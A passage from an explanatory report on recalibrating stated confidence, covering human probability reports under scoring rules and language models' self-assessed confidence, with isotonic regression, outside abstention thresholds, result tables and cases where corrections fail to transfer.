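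The method fails where the curve is flat. If someone reports 50% for every known probability between 40% and 60%, a later report of 50% could correspond to any probability in that range. Offerman and colleagues asked 93 people about known probabilities from 5% to 100%. People reported exactly 50% on 15.3% of occasions, although it was the right answer on only 5%.

Reporting 50% is attractive partly because it guarantees the same payment under a quadratic scoring rule whichever outcome occurs. In 2011, Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker proposed removing this guarantee by adding a fixed sum to the payment for one outcome. An honest report still has the highest average payment, and if the sum is large enough, no report pays the same for both outcomes. They did not test the idea in an experiment.

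The correction is also laborious, because each person needs a separate curve. A shared curve can make honest reports worse. Suppose half of a group reports 80% when the known probability is 80%, and the other half reports 60%. The average report is 70%, so a correction based on the average would change 70% to 80% and raise the honest half's reports above 80%.

### Recalibrating a model and deciding for it

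The usual correction for a model replaces its stated confidence with the share of answers given at similar confidence that turned out to be right. If a model reports 95% and is right 80% of the time, recalibration changes the report to 80%, whether the model's internal estimate was too high or its report overstated that estimate. The method for people corrects these two errors separately.

Moon showed each model its own answer in a new conversation, asked whether it was correct, and took the probability the model gave to "true" as its self-assessment. He then used isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting probabilities that never fall as the self-assessment rises. Suppose a model has 100 answers with a self-assessment of 60%, 100 with 80% and 100 with 95%, and gets 40, 38 and 70 of them right. The answers rated 80% were correct slightly less often than those rated 60%, so the procedure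 pools the two groups and assigns both 39%. It assigns 70% to the answers rated 95%.

A separate program can then apply the threshold. With a 50% threshold, it would release only the answers with a corrected probability of 70% and replace the others with "I don't know". The model never has to interpret the scoring rule, and raising the threshold can never increase the number of answers.

The table compares this method with the "I abstain" line, averaged over Moon's 12 small checkpoints. The last two columns use the scale that gives credit for abstaining and show the score minus what declining every question would earn.

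| Threshold | Answered, "I abstain" line | Answered, outside threshold | Accuracy, "I abstain" line | Accuracy, outside threshold | Gain, "I abstain" line | Gain, outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | +0.025 | +0.092 |
| 75% | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | +0.008 | +0.012 |
| 90% | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.005 | +0.001 |

The outside threshold was clearly better at 50%, where it beat the line for all 12 checkpoints. The difference at 75% could be chance, and regrading about two replies per checkpoint would erase it. The gain at 50% seems to come from answering more questions, because the self-assessments were not clearly better at selecting right answers when Moon compared equal numbers of answers. Better selection could still have helped a lot, since a perfect judge who released only the right answers would have gained 0.237 at 50%.

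For these results, the correction was fitted using the correct answers to other questions from the same pool. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to the more obscure facts in PopQA, the models answered 29% of the questions at a threshold of 75% and scored 0.066 lower than if they had declined every question. This implies only about half of those answers were right. When fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the correction was too cautious, but at a threshold of 50% it still beat the "I abstain" line by 0.104. Fitting the correction on easier questions is therefore more dangerous than fitting it on harder ones.

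The number of labeled answers used for recalibration also matters. For the released OLMo 3 model at 75%, with a penalty of 3 for errors, the outside threshold scored −0.887 without recalibration. Recalibrating with 100 labeled answers raised the score to −0.042, and 200 raised it to +0.023. Using all 2,540 raised it only slightly further, to +0.036.

Wang and colleagues applied a threshold to the confidence levels that models wrote out, without recalibrating them. They divided each score by 1 plus the penalty to make results under different penalties comparable. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, applying the threshold raised the ten models' scores by 0.31 to 0.69. Every model still scored below zero, the score it would have received for declining every question.

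The scores improved largely because the rule stopped the models from answering. GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51%, far below the 91% or more that the rule required, and its score rose from −0.69 to almost exactly zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash stated 85% on average and was usually wrong, so many false answers passed the threshold and its score reached only −0.46. An outside threshold fixes a model's failure to act on its confidence, but recalibration is also necessary when that confidence is too high.

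### When correction fails

A correction relies on the distortion staying the same, and a new prompt can change it. Kim and Kang fitted corrections to token confidence measured after one text, then applied them to the confidence in the same answers measured after the other. With isotonic regression, the average squared error was 0.20 or less when they fitted and tested the correction with the same text. It rose to about 0.32 when they switched texts, in either direction. Reporting 50% for every answer would have given an error of 0.25, so the transferred correction was worse than using no information about the answers.

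Further training can have the same effect. Moon's best temperature for OLMo 3, the number used to soften its overconfident probabilities, was 2.19 before preference training and 3.57 after it. For a question with two options, these temperatures lower a raw probability of 95% to about 79% and 70%, respectively. A developer who kept the old correction would leave much of the new overconfidence in place. The known-probability questions take little enough work to repeat after every change to the prompt or model, but a new set of labeled answers takes more.

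Correction can't separate answers that a model reported with the same confidence. In Dai and Wang's experiment, Qwen3-235B bunched its reports at 95%. Recalibration can change that 95% to 83%, but a program would then release all of those answers at a threshold of 75% and none at 90%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's reports in *Confidence Bench* nearly all fell close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, so moving a threshold between those ranges would change which answers are released very little. To distinguish such answers, the developer needs a finer measure, such as the probability the model gives to "true" when it checks its own answer.

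Reports from people can be almost as hard to invert as identical reports, even when they differ. If someone's report rises only from 52% to 54% as the known probability goes from 60% to 70%, a one-point slip on the slider changes the corrected belief by five points.
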